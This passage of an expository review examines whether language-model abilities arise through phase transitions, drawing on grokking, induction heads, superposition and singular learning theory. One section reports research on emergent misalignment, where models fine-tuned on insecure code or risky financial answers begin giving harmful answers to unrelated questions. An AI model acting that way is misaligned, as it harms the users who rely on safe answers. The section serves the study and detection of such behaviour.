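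Exact-match accuracy is not a true order parameter in the ten-token example, because it is never exactly zero, even when it is too small for an ordinary test to detect. The exam results of Du and colleagues are a better candidate, since the probability of the right option stays at chance over a range of losses. However, an exam score describes only one task, whereas magnetisation describes the whole magnet, and eight other tasks showed no threshold in the same models. The best hint of a shared change is that the four thresholds coincide even though the tests differ in language and in the kind of answer they require.

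*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same moment in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is stronger evidence of a reorganisation than a jump in one score, but it doesn't show that the change gets sharper in larger models, which a physicist would want to know next.

Sharpening is hard even to define on a plot of ability against model size. Physicists vary a magnet's temperature at a fixed size, then repeat the experiment with a bigger magnet to see whether the transition becomes more abrupt. The usual plot for language models has the number of parameters on the horizontal axis, so that number has to serve as both temperature and size, and there is no separate size to increase toward infinity. A bigger magnet is also more of the same material, whereas developers train each larger network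 from scratch and it ends up with different weights.

A fairer test would vary something other than size, such as the share of relevant training data, in models of several sizes, and check whether the change from failure to success happens over a narrower range in larger models. The Qwen2.5 experiment comes close. Its larger model needed a smaller share of questions, which shows that the threshold moved, but two sizes are too few to show that the change became sharper.

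Answer length can't stand in for system size either. Suppose the loss per token is c/N for a model with N parameters, which is roughly the rate of improvement implied by the GPT-3 addition scores. An answer of L tokens is then right with probability e^(−Lc/N). Doubling L has the same effect as halving N, so longer answers move the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper on these plots, which show model size on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy goes from 10 to 90 per cent as models grow about 22-fold, whether the answer has five tokens or 500.

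The remaining criterion is a single control parameter, and "scale" is not one. Krakauer and colleagues note that the literature uses the word for the data, the model and the computing cluster. Developers usually give a larger model more computation and often more data, so these quantities depend on one another. Wei and colleagues also accept that no single measure captures scale, and suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. In their examples, GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while a LaMDA model with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM's better training data may be one reason.

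Training loss is a better counterpart to temperature than model size is, because models of different sizes fall on one curve when their abilities are plotted against it. Physicists can plot magnetisation against energy, so it matters little that developers can't set the loss directly as an experimenter sets a temperature. The bigger problem is that the loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to a model trained on different data.

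### Percolation models

Some researchers have tried to build models that meet the criteria, using percolation, the study of how separate pieces join into a connected whole. Take a large number of points and link pairs of them at random, so that each point has c links on average. If c is less than 1, the points form only small clusters. If c is more than 1, one giant cluster contains a fraction S of all the points, where

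S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S appears on both sides of the equation because a point belongs to the giant cluster if at least one of its neighbours does, much as each spin in the mean-field equation depends on the average of the others. S is zero up to c = 1, about 0.18 at c = 1.1 and about 0.80 at c = 2. Here c is the control parameter and S is the order parameter. The change becomes perfectly sharp as the number of points goes to infinity.

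*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies the idea of a phase transition to transformers that learn an artificial formal language. In its account, a network first learns general structure and then improves suddenly at several narrower tasks, often after a delay. The paper compares learning the language's type constraints (rules about what kinds of things can go together) to the parts of a graph joining up. It leaves open whether the same approach could predict when abilities appear in ordinary language models.

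*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (Gokhale, 2023) describes training as movement on a graph whose points are algorithms that a network might carry out. Each algorithm has a "fallibility", which measures how far its output probabilities are from the correct ones, summed over all possible inputs. The waiting time for a step that raises fallibility by ΔF grows as e^(βΔF), where β is a constant, so a network can get stuck at a mediocre algorithm surrounded by worse ones. A larger network can express more algorithms, and Gokhale describes the appearance of new abilities in larger networks as percolation on this graph.

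In these models, a sudden change has a definite cause, which a plot of scores cannot show. But using Gokhale's model to predict an ability would require knowing which algorithms a real network can reach and how they are linked. Gokhale considers it too difficult for now to calculate the rates of the steps from the weights, so the model uses simple rates chosen to match observed performance. It therefore shows that percolation could produce sudden abilities, but doesn't establish that it does so in language models.

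### What follows for forecasting

Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" for a change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. But physicists often locate phase transitions by studying small systems. For example, they estimate the critical temperature of an infinite magnet by simulating small grids, where the change is gradual, and tracking how it steepens and shifts in temperature as the grid grows. If new abilities were phase transitions of this kind, tests on small models might give considerable warning of them.

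Forecasters can already avoid some surprises by using continuous scores and large tests, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends additional plots that separate easy and hard questions, because a mixture of the two can create an apparent threshold. It also recommends comparing prompts with and without solved examples, because a model may be working out the task from the examples instead of relying on what it learned in training.

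These precautions will not catch every new ability. The loss threshold for an ability is useful once some model has crossed it, but until then a flat performance curve doesn't show where the threshold lies. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters with no major change to either.

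Because results vary with the random seed, Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the probability that a training run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. If one small model in five learns a skill, a developer who trains just one has an 80% chance of missing it and may wrongly conclude that the skill needs a larger model. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where a missed warning can lead to harm.

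It is uncertain how far these findings apply to today's largest models. The original dispute was about models from the early 2020s, and the studies with many seeds used small networks because training large ones repeatedly is expensive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

Wei and colleagues' definition of "emergent" only describes the shape of a plot of scores, so the word in that sense adds little to the plot. It can also mislead by suggesting a collective change inside the network that the scores don't show. Havlík is right that arguments over metrics and loss thresholds do not settle whether a network has emergent properties. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models perform better but there is no evidence of a whole that exceeds its parts. That remark doesn't settle the question either.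 An emergent property can change smoothly, as temperature does when a gas warms, so a smooth curve is not evidence against emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a model succeeds at a task and has also formed new coarse-grained internal representations. A model could form such representations gradually, with no jump in its scores, or its scores could jump just because it learned the answer format. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to tell these cases apart.

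## Do networks reorganise internally when their behaviour changes suddenly?

The most complete record of a sudden change inside a network comes from research on clock-style addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

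The network soon got every training sum right, but for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) it did badly on unseen sums because it had only memorised answers. At around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking. The test loss, which is a continuous score, also dropped suddenly, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain the sudden change.

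### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn changes nothing. The network combines the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

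cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then scores each possible answer c in proportion to cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

One frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones. The right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. This network uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6, because the waves peak together only at the right answer.

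The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies cut it by 70 per cent. According to the account, the network's 512 neurons affect the output through only ten directions in their activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. The ten directions can therefore summarise the 512 neurons in a small effective theory of the network's last step.

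### Before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed from the output. It stays low if the network has memorised its answers, because it then hardly uses those frequencies, and is high if the network relies on the algorithm.

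| Epochs | Inside the network | Visible performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | Training sums right, other sums mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, weights shrink | No visible change |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling, weights shrink sharply | Test loss drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore formed during the 8,000 epochs in which the network's performance seemed stuck. The jump came afterwards, while training was removing the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute both stages to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weights then stay large only if they keep reducing the training loss, and the trigonometric method fits the training data with smaller weights than memorising does. Networks trained without weight decay or a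 similar constraint did not grok. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

The network does reorganise internally during grokking, but gradually. Grokking also differs from a magnet's phase transition because its curve follows the network over time as it moves towards a stable state. A magnet's curve shows which state is stable at each temperature.

Later work found something closer to a control parameter in the amount of training data, which acts somewhat like a temperature because changing it alters which solution is stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes an account in which memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. Memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, but the addition algorithm needs the same weight for any number.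 The account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when researchers continue training it on a much smaller set of examples.

### Induction heads

A sudden internal change also happens in ordinary language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict it. This takes two heads in different layers. One copies information about each token to the token after it, and the other uses that information to find the token that followed A last time.

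In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. During the same period, induction heads formed and the training loss showed a bump.

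The models' mistakes fit this explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each token's key, the label that attention uses to find it, could include information about the previous token. This change allows an induction head to form in a single layer. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning.

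For large models, the evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues mention that models might learn a more general skill at this point, such as how to combine layers, which then produces both induction heads and other mechanisms. They compare the change to melting ice, but they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, too few to tell whether the change gets sharper as models grow.

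Researchers have since studied how induction heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified task and transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of all weights. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head. They also found that the time an induction head takes to form grows as the square of the input length.

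That is the sort of law physicists hope for, since it uses a few variables to predict when a change will happen. However, Muşat and colleagues obtained it by first simplifying the system, much as Weiss did with the magnet.

### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers measured this internal structure by how well they could recover a sentence's grammar from the attention patterns. They measured the corresponding grammatical ability by how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one.

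In Chen and colleagues' experiments, measures of internal structure and behaviour both rose abruptly, and internal structure rose first. The change coincided with a steep drop in the loss lasting 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. All three runs, which had different random seeds, showed this order, and the jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores.

Order alone doesn't show that the structure produces the ability, so Chen and colleagues trained other models with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. The penalised models did not show the usual jump in grammatical ability. After 100,000 steps they chose the right sentence 67 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for ordinary models. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But guessing would score 50 per cent, so the penalised models kept about 70 per cent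 of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The structure is better described as necessary for the jump and for part of the ability.

Another experiment makes it less clear that the structure is the best way to learn grammar. Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps and then removed it. At 100,000 steps these models predicted missing words slightly better than ordinary ones, though the advantage faded with longer training. The penalty had let the models learn a different strategy earlier, one that the grammatical structure normally crowds out. Removing the penalty while that strategy was forming gave the worst results. This resembles how strongly matter responds to small disturbances near a critical point, but the experiment used only three seeds per setting, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

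Comparing finished models would not have revealed any of this, because Chen and colleagues found no correlation across random seeds between the strength of the grammatical structure and the models' abilities. Krakauer and colleagues treat a fall in loss accompanied by new syntactic structure as possible evidence of emergence.

### Phase diagrams for superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports changes in how networks store features. A layer with m units has room for m features at right angles. Superposition means storing more than m features, in directions that partly overlap. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference matters less when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

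The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list Wx, and is trained to rebuild x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In this case x had 20 features of decreasing importance, and Wx had five numbers. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important and dropped the rest. When features were active less often, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements.

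Two features and a single dimension are enough to show where a boundary comes from. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, takes a random value between 0 and 1 when active, and is otherwise zero. An error in the second feature counts r times as much as an error in the first. The network could store the first feature and always guess the average for the second, which has an expected cost of r(p/3 − p²/4). Or it could store the two in opposite directions. It then makes mistakes only when both are active, and the expected cost is (1 + r)p²/6. Superposition is cheaper when

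p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

The boundary is at p = 0.57 when the two features are equally important, and at p = 0.16 when the second matters a tenth as much as the first. As p crosses the boundary, the solution with the lower loss changes abruptly from ignoring the second feature to storing it in full. Plotting the boundary against p and r gives a rough phase diagram, although real training can also find solutions between these two.

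This sharp switch involves only two features. A small magnet changes smoothly with temperature because heat mixes all its arrangements. But at absolute zero it settles into the arrangement with the lowest energy, which can change abruptly when the magnetic field reverses, even for a single spin. A network trained to its lowest possible loss resembles the magnet at absolute zero, so a sharp boundary in its phase diagram is not evidence that many parts are acting together.

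Elhage and colleagues also mention a phenomenon "qualitatively similar to the fractional quantum Hall effect", which Laughlin explained. Both have plateaus. As sparsity changes, the number of dimensions per feature in the network tends to stay at simple values, such as one half when features form opposite pairs. In the fractional Hall effect, the conductance stays at simple fractions of e²/h, such as one third. But the network's fractions come from the geometry of a few feature vectors, while those in the Hall effect come from the correlated motion of a huge number of electrons. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from the toy model.

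### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which gives a more general explanation of why learning might switch between solutions. The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns each possible set of weights a probability in proportion to how well that set fits the data, instead of choosing one set.

Suppose a type of solution has an average loss of L per example. After n examples, the belief in any one such setting of the weights is proportional to e^(−nL). Nearby settings count too if their loss is higher by no more than about 1/n, and the volume they occupy shrinks as n^(−λ). Multiplying the two gives the total belief in this type of solution. The negative logarithm of that total is its cost, which apart from smaller terms is

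nL + λ ln n

The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss within 1/n of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to 1/n, so λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect and the loss is just w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to 1/√n, so λ = ½. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters that all matter, λ = d/2. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller because many changes to the weights have no effect on the output. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that a simpler solution in this theory has a smaller λ, not fewer parameters.

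Now compare a simple solution that makes some errors with a complex one that makes none.

| Examples, n | Cost with L = 0.01 and λ = 5 | Cost with L = 0 and λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 461 |
| 48,560 | 540 | 540 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 576 |

With few examples, the simple solution has the lower penalty because its errors have not yet added up. The preference switches near n = 48,500 examples. Both penalties change smoothly, but the probability of each solution depends exponentially on its penalty, so the odds reach ten to one within about 250 examples on either side of the switch.

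The cost has the same mathematical form as the free energy of a magnet, with the loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. The switch between solutions also sharpens as λ grows, just as physicists expect a phase transition to sharpen in a larger system. If both values of λ were ten times as large, the crossing would be near 600,000 examples, but the odds would still go from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one against it within about 500 examples. That is less than 0.1% of the total, compared with about 1% before. Here λ behaves like the size of the system, which has no counterpart in plots of ability against model size.

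But developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. *Math for AI safety* points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to gradient descent. Researchers usually treat the Bayesian version as an idealisation, use it to predict stages of learning and test the predictions on real networks. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls this the recipe of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms during training.

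In grokking, both the memorising and the generalising solutions fit the training sums, so L is close to zero for both and λ decides between them. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as having this role when two solutions have equal loss. If the generalising solution has the smaller λ, a Bayesian learner would prefer it as soon as both solutions fit. The formula doesn't explain why gradient descent took thousands of epochs to reach it.

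The theory more naturally predicts the opposite order, from simple solutions with large errors to complex ones with small errors. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and likewise predicts that simple, poor strategies give way to complex, better ones.

### Measuring stages of learning

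Researchers can estimate a local version of λ around the weights that training has reached. *Math for AI safety* reports that these estimates jump as new internal structure forms. So far, most of the evidence comes from fairly small networks, and its validation is preliminary. Researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters, but finding structures in a trained model does not show how they formed.

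Small language models seem to learn in a definite order. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland and colleagues had identified in one such model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Next, heads that attend to the previous token begin to form, followed by induction heads. The previous-token heads have to form first because induction heads depend on information from them. Hoogland and colleagues identified the fifth stage as distinct but did not determine what mainly changed in it. An interpreter can therefore detect a new stage from a measurement without knowing what the network has learned.

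An artificial language makes it easier to match stages of learning to structures inside a network, because the researchers know the language's rules. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence has a hidden tree that groups its words into phrases, and the models had to predict the last word. The loss fell in stages. The models first used only the statistics of three-word sequences and later learned the grammar's rules. Using probes, which are simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, the researchers linked each stage to a new representation of part of the hidden tree. A probe alone can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

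### Does emergent misalignment have an internal transition?

Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's general conduct after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to innocent questions about other subjects. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reported that the change in conduct was sharp and came with a matching change in the model's weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two changes reliably happen together.

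The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Fine-tuning left the original weights fixed and adjusted only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The model trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, or on safe, then risky, then safe.

The behavioural measure was the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This share is the obvious candidate for an order parameter, although its cut-offs can make a gradual change look sudden. The internal measure compared the directions from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps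 later. It is −1 if training is moving the weights in a straight line and +1 if they have doubled back.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment. The adapter's path also turned sharply at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but the turn did not match the changes in behaviour. In later phases the path kept swinging back and forth whether the model's behaviour was getting better or worse. The comparison is limited because the sharp turn comes from runs with the smallest adapter, the behaviour comes from runs with a larger one, and they tested only one model. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat such a turn as a reliable sign of misalignment.

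An apparent change in behaviour also turned out to depend on the length of the training answers. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky training did not misalign it again. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky training misaligned the model again. The first result alone might have suggested that the model had settled into a new, stable state.

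Nanda and colleagues had more success partly because their internal measures were more specific. They knew which computation they were looking for and what would happen if they removed it. The direction of an adapter's path can change for many reasons, so we can't tell from the change alone what the model now computes.

### A change in the weights as networks grow

All these experiments follow a network during training, but Krakauer and colleagues also describe a finding by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard about network size. As network size increases, test loss sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues don't regard this pattern as evidence of emergence, because simple curve-fitting methods can produce it too. But Guth and Ménard found that the organisation of the weights changes at the peak.

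According to Krakauer and colleagues, the spectrum of the weights changes from exponential to scale-free at the peak of the test loss. The spectrum lists how much the weights vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from most to least. In an exponential spectrum, the variation falls by a fixed factor every so many directions, so only a limited number of directions matter. In a scale-free spectrum, it falls as a power of the position in the list, with no such cut-off. For example, if an exponential spectrum falls by a factor of 2.7 every 30 directions, the weights vary about 8,000 times less along the 300th direction than along the 30th. If a scale-free spectrum falls in inverse proportion to position, they vary only ten times less.

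This change affected the whole network rather than a single task. Scale-free patterns are also typical of matter at a critical point. Krakauer and colleagues call the finding persuasive evidence of an emergent capability in a convolutional network, a type often used for images. They cited it as work still in preparation, so it needs independent confirmation.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, found that only the exponential part of the spectrum contributed to a network's classification accuracy. In a layer 128 neurons wide, about 30 directions carried the useful information, and discarding the others did not reduce accuracy. Different training runs also shared the same main directions. A similar test would be needed to tell whether the extra directions in a scale-free spectrum are useful.

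### From small networks to large ones

A large language model could go through many small, sudden changes like these at different times while its loss curve stays smooth, because the loss averages over all kinds of text. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic would hardly affect it. The formation of induction heads is visible in the loss because repeated text is so common.

Finding these internal changes in large models is much harder than in the modular-addition network. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Larger models use more and bigger circuits. Interventions in small models show that a sudden change in behaviour can depend on identifiable structure inside a network, but researchers can't infer from them how common such cases are in large models.

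The measures also have limited use as warnings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Calculating the restricted loss, for example, requires knowing which five frequencies the network ends up using, and another training run may use different ones. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. A developer who already understands a mechanism from one model could look for its early signs in the next, but she would have no such measure for an ability that no model has shown before.

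## Do networks have simpler higher-level descriptions that predict what they do?

Researchers understand the clock-addition network well because a few angles are enough to predict its answers. Krakauer and colleagues set a similar minimum requirement for any claim of emergence in a language model. They ask for summary variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to the underlying weights and activations.

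Such a summary "screens off" the detail, meaning that adding the detail to the summary does not improve the prediction. For example, on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 and 3 + 4 both equal 7. If the network's summary is the angle for the sum, its answer should not depend on which pair of numbers produced that angle.

### The five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term emergence typically applies when at least some of them hold.

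The first is scaling, where adding more parts of a similar kind produces a new internal organisation with a short description. In a flock, each bird only avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them, but the flock steers round obstacles. A break in a scaling law is one possible sign of such a change. Suppose a network's loss falls by 5 per cent with each doubling of size up to a billion weights, and by 10 per cent with each doubling after that. A single power law no longer fits, so something may have changed inside the larger networks. The most persuasive example of reorganisation with size that Krakauer and colleagues give is Guth and Ménard's finding about the spectrum of the weights.

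Criticality is a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that reorganises a system. A jump in performance alone isn't enough. For example, Krakauer and colleagues do not count it as emergence when a program is useless until someone writes its last loop and then works perfectly.

A network performs compression only if it forms a compressed representation and uses it. Researchers can often compress a table of activations, just as they can a photograph, but this doesn't show that the network uses the compressed version.

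The fourth condition is a novel basis. A basis is a set of elements that combine to reproduce a much larger set of data, as letters combine into words. The clock-addition network seems to meet this condition, because it represents 113 numbers with ten waves. Krakauer and colleagues say relatively little is known about whether large language models have anything similar.

The last condition is generalisation, where what a system learns on one task helps it with different ones. In the brain, groups of neurons that map space also process non-spatial information. Krakauer and colleagues see some evidence of generalisation in language models, which can continue a series of numbers from a physical system although they were trained on text. But the training data are usually secret, so it is hard to rule out that a model has memorised similar examples, and several abilities once called emergent later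 proved fragile.

These conditions help us decide where to look, but they do not specify how accurate a higher-level description has to be. Carroll and Parola point out that throwing away detail usually makes accurate prediction impossible, so it is a special fact about a system that it has a summary that still predicts well. Their commuting test allows for some error and a limited range, so an effective theory of a network should come with an error rate and a range of inputs. An account without these may be correct and useful, but it is only a partial description.

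The account of the clock-addition network meets this standard, because researchers can measure its error over every possible sum. Gross and colleagues' account of networks that pick the largest of four numbers is stronger, because it comes with a guaranteed accuracy over all inputs. Both accounts describe tiny networks that each do only one task.

### Swapping states between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The paper compares studying a deep network with studying the weather or an economy, which also have many small, densely connected variables. Researchers had already applied the theory to weather patterns and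 human brains.

Researchers can test a higher-level description of a network with an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes a + b, stores the sum in certain activations, and then adds c. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again, but partway through she replaces those activations with the ones from the second run. If she is right, this changes the stored sum from 3 to 9. The network still adds the original c, so it should output 9 + 3 = 12.

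An output of 12 supports her account but doesn't settle it. If the activations really held b + c, the network would add the original a to 5 + 6, which also gives 12. Changing the last number in the second run from 6 to 10 separates these possibilities:

| What the copied activations hold | Output when the second run is (4, 5, 6) | Output when the second run is (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
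| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and record how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. The test can supply both things an effective theory needs, an error rate (the share of pairs that fail) and a range (the digits from 0 to 9).

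The interchange test closely resembles the requirement that coarse-graining and evolution commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Making a swap in the network should give the same output as the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. The interchange test is stricter in one respect, because a swap can put the network into a state that no input would produce. If the algorithm still predicts the output, it probably describes how the network works and not just what it usually does.

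The researcher also has to find the activations that hold a + b. A single neuron seldom holds the sum, since networks often spread a feature over many neurons. She therefore needs an alignment map, a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. One method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activations to swap.

### When the map does the work

A flexible map can make the test too easy. For example, a network might keep a, b and c in three units and add them all in its last step, never computing a + b separately. Copying any one unit from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run gives 9, which fails the test. But the researcher could describe the three units as holding a + b, b and c, which are 3, 2 and 3 in the (1, 2, 3) run. If she changes a + b to 9 and leaves b and c alone, the unit for a has to become 7. The network then outputs 7 + 2 + 3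 = 12 and passes the test, although only the map computed a + b.

This map is linear, so it can only form weighted sums of the activations. An unrestricted map could do any calculation with the information in a layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under reasonable assumptions such maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, which makes causal abstraction without limits on the map "trivial and uninformative".

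Most interpretability researchers use linear maps because they believe networks represent features as directions. If that is true, restricting maps to linear ones does little harm, but if networks store some features in a more complicated way, linear maps will miss them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how models encode information.

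Successful interchange tests still have value despite their proof, but the map has to count as part of the description. Gross and colleagues did something similar when they counted how many numbers their explanation left to look up. If a map needs more adjustable numbers than the network has weights, the description isn't simpler than the network, even if it predicts every swap correctly. Counting the map rules out the worst cases, but researchers must still judge how complicated a map may be.

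### A board inside a network

Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The network trained only on lists of moves, but researchers found a representation of the board in its activations.

The board is a natural summary variable because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. If the network uses the board in the same way, it has learned a coarse-graining of its input, and knowing the earlier moves as well would not help predict its output.

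Krakauer and colleagues treat this as possible evidence of emergence through compression, without an increase in scale. They describe the representation as causally relevant, but also say there was only weak evidence that it was responsible for the network's ability to predict legal moves. Both can be true, because changing the representation may affect the output even if the network normally relies partly on something else.

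Another reported claim is that the internal model is a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb that each cover only some situations. One such rule might infer the colour of a square from a few recent moves without working out the whole position. A large collection of these rules could produce a mostly correct board without containing anything like the short rules of Othello.

This challenge affects the claim that the network has a compact mechanism more than the claim that the board is a good summary. If the rules of thumb always gave the right board, someone could predict the network's moves from the board without knowing how the network computed it. But where the rules fail, the network's board would differ from the real one, and predicting those failures would require knowing the rules. How often the rules fail, and in which positions, therefore matters more than how many rules there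 are.

Predicting the next move well is also weak evidence that a network represents the right board position, because two different positions can have the same legal moves. Krakauer and colleagues note more generally that next-token prediction is a fragile measure of whether a network has recovered a "world model". On their account, Othello-GPT has a promising set of summary variables, but the law connecting them to its moves is less secure, so the higher-level description is partial.

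### Graphs of a language model's computation

A large language model has no obvious counterpart to the Othello board, so researchers have to look for both its summary variables and the laws those variables follow. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Because features are already coarse-grainings, these graphs describe the model at a higher level than its weights.

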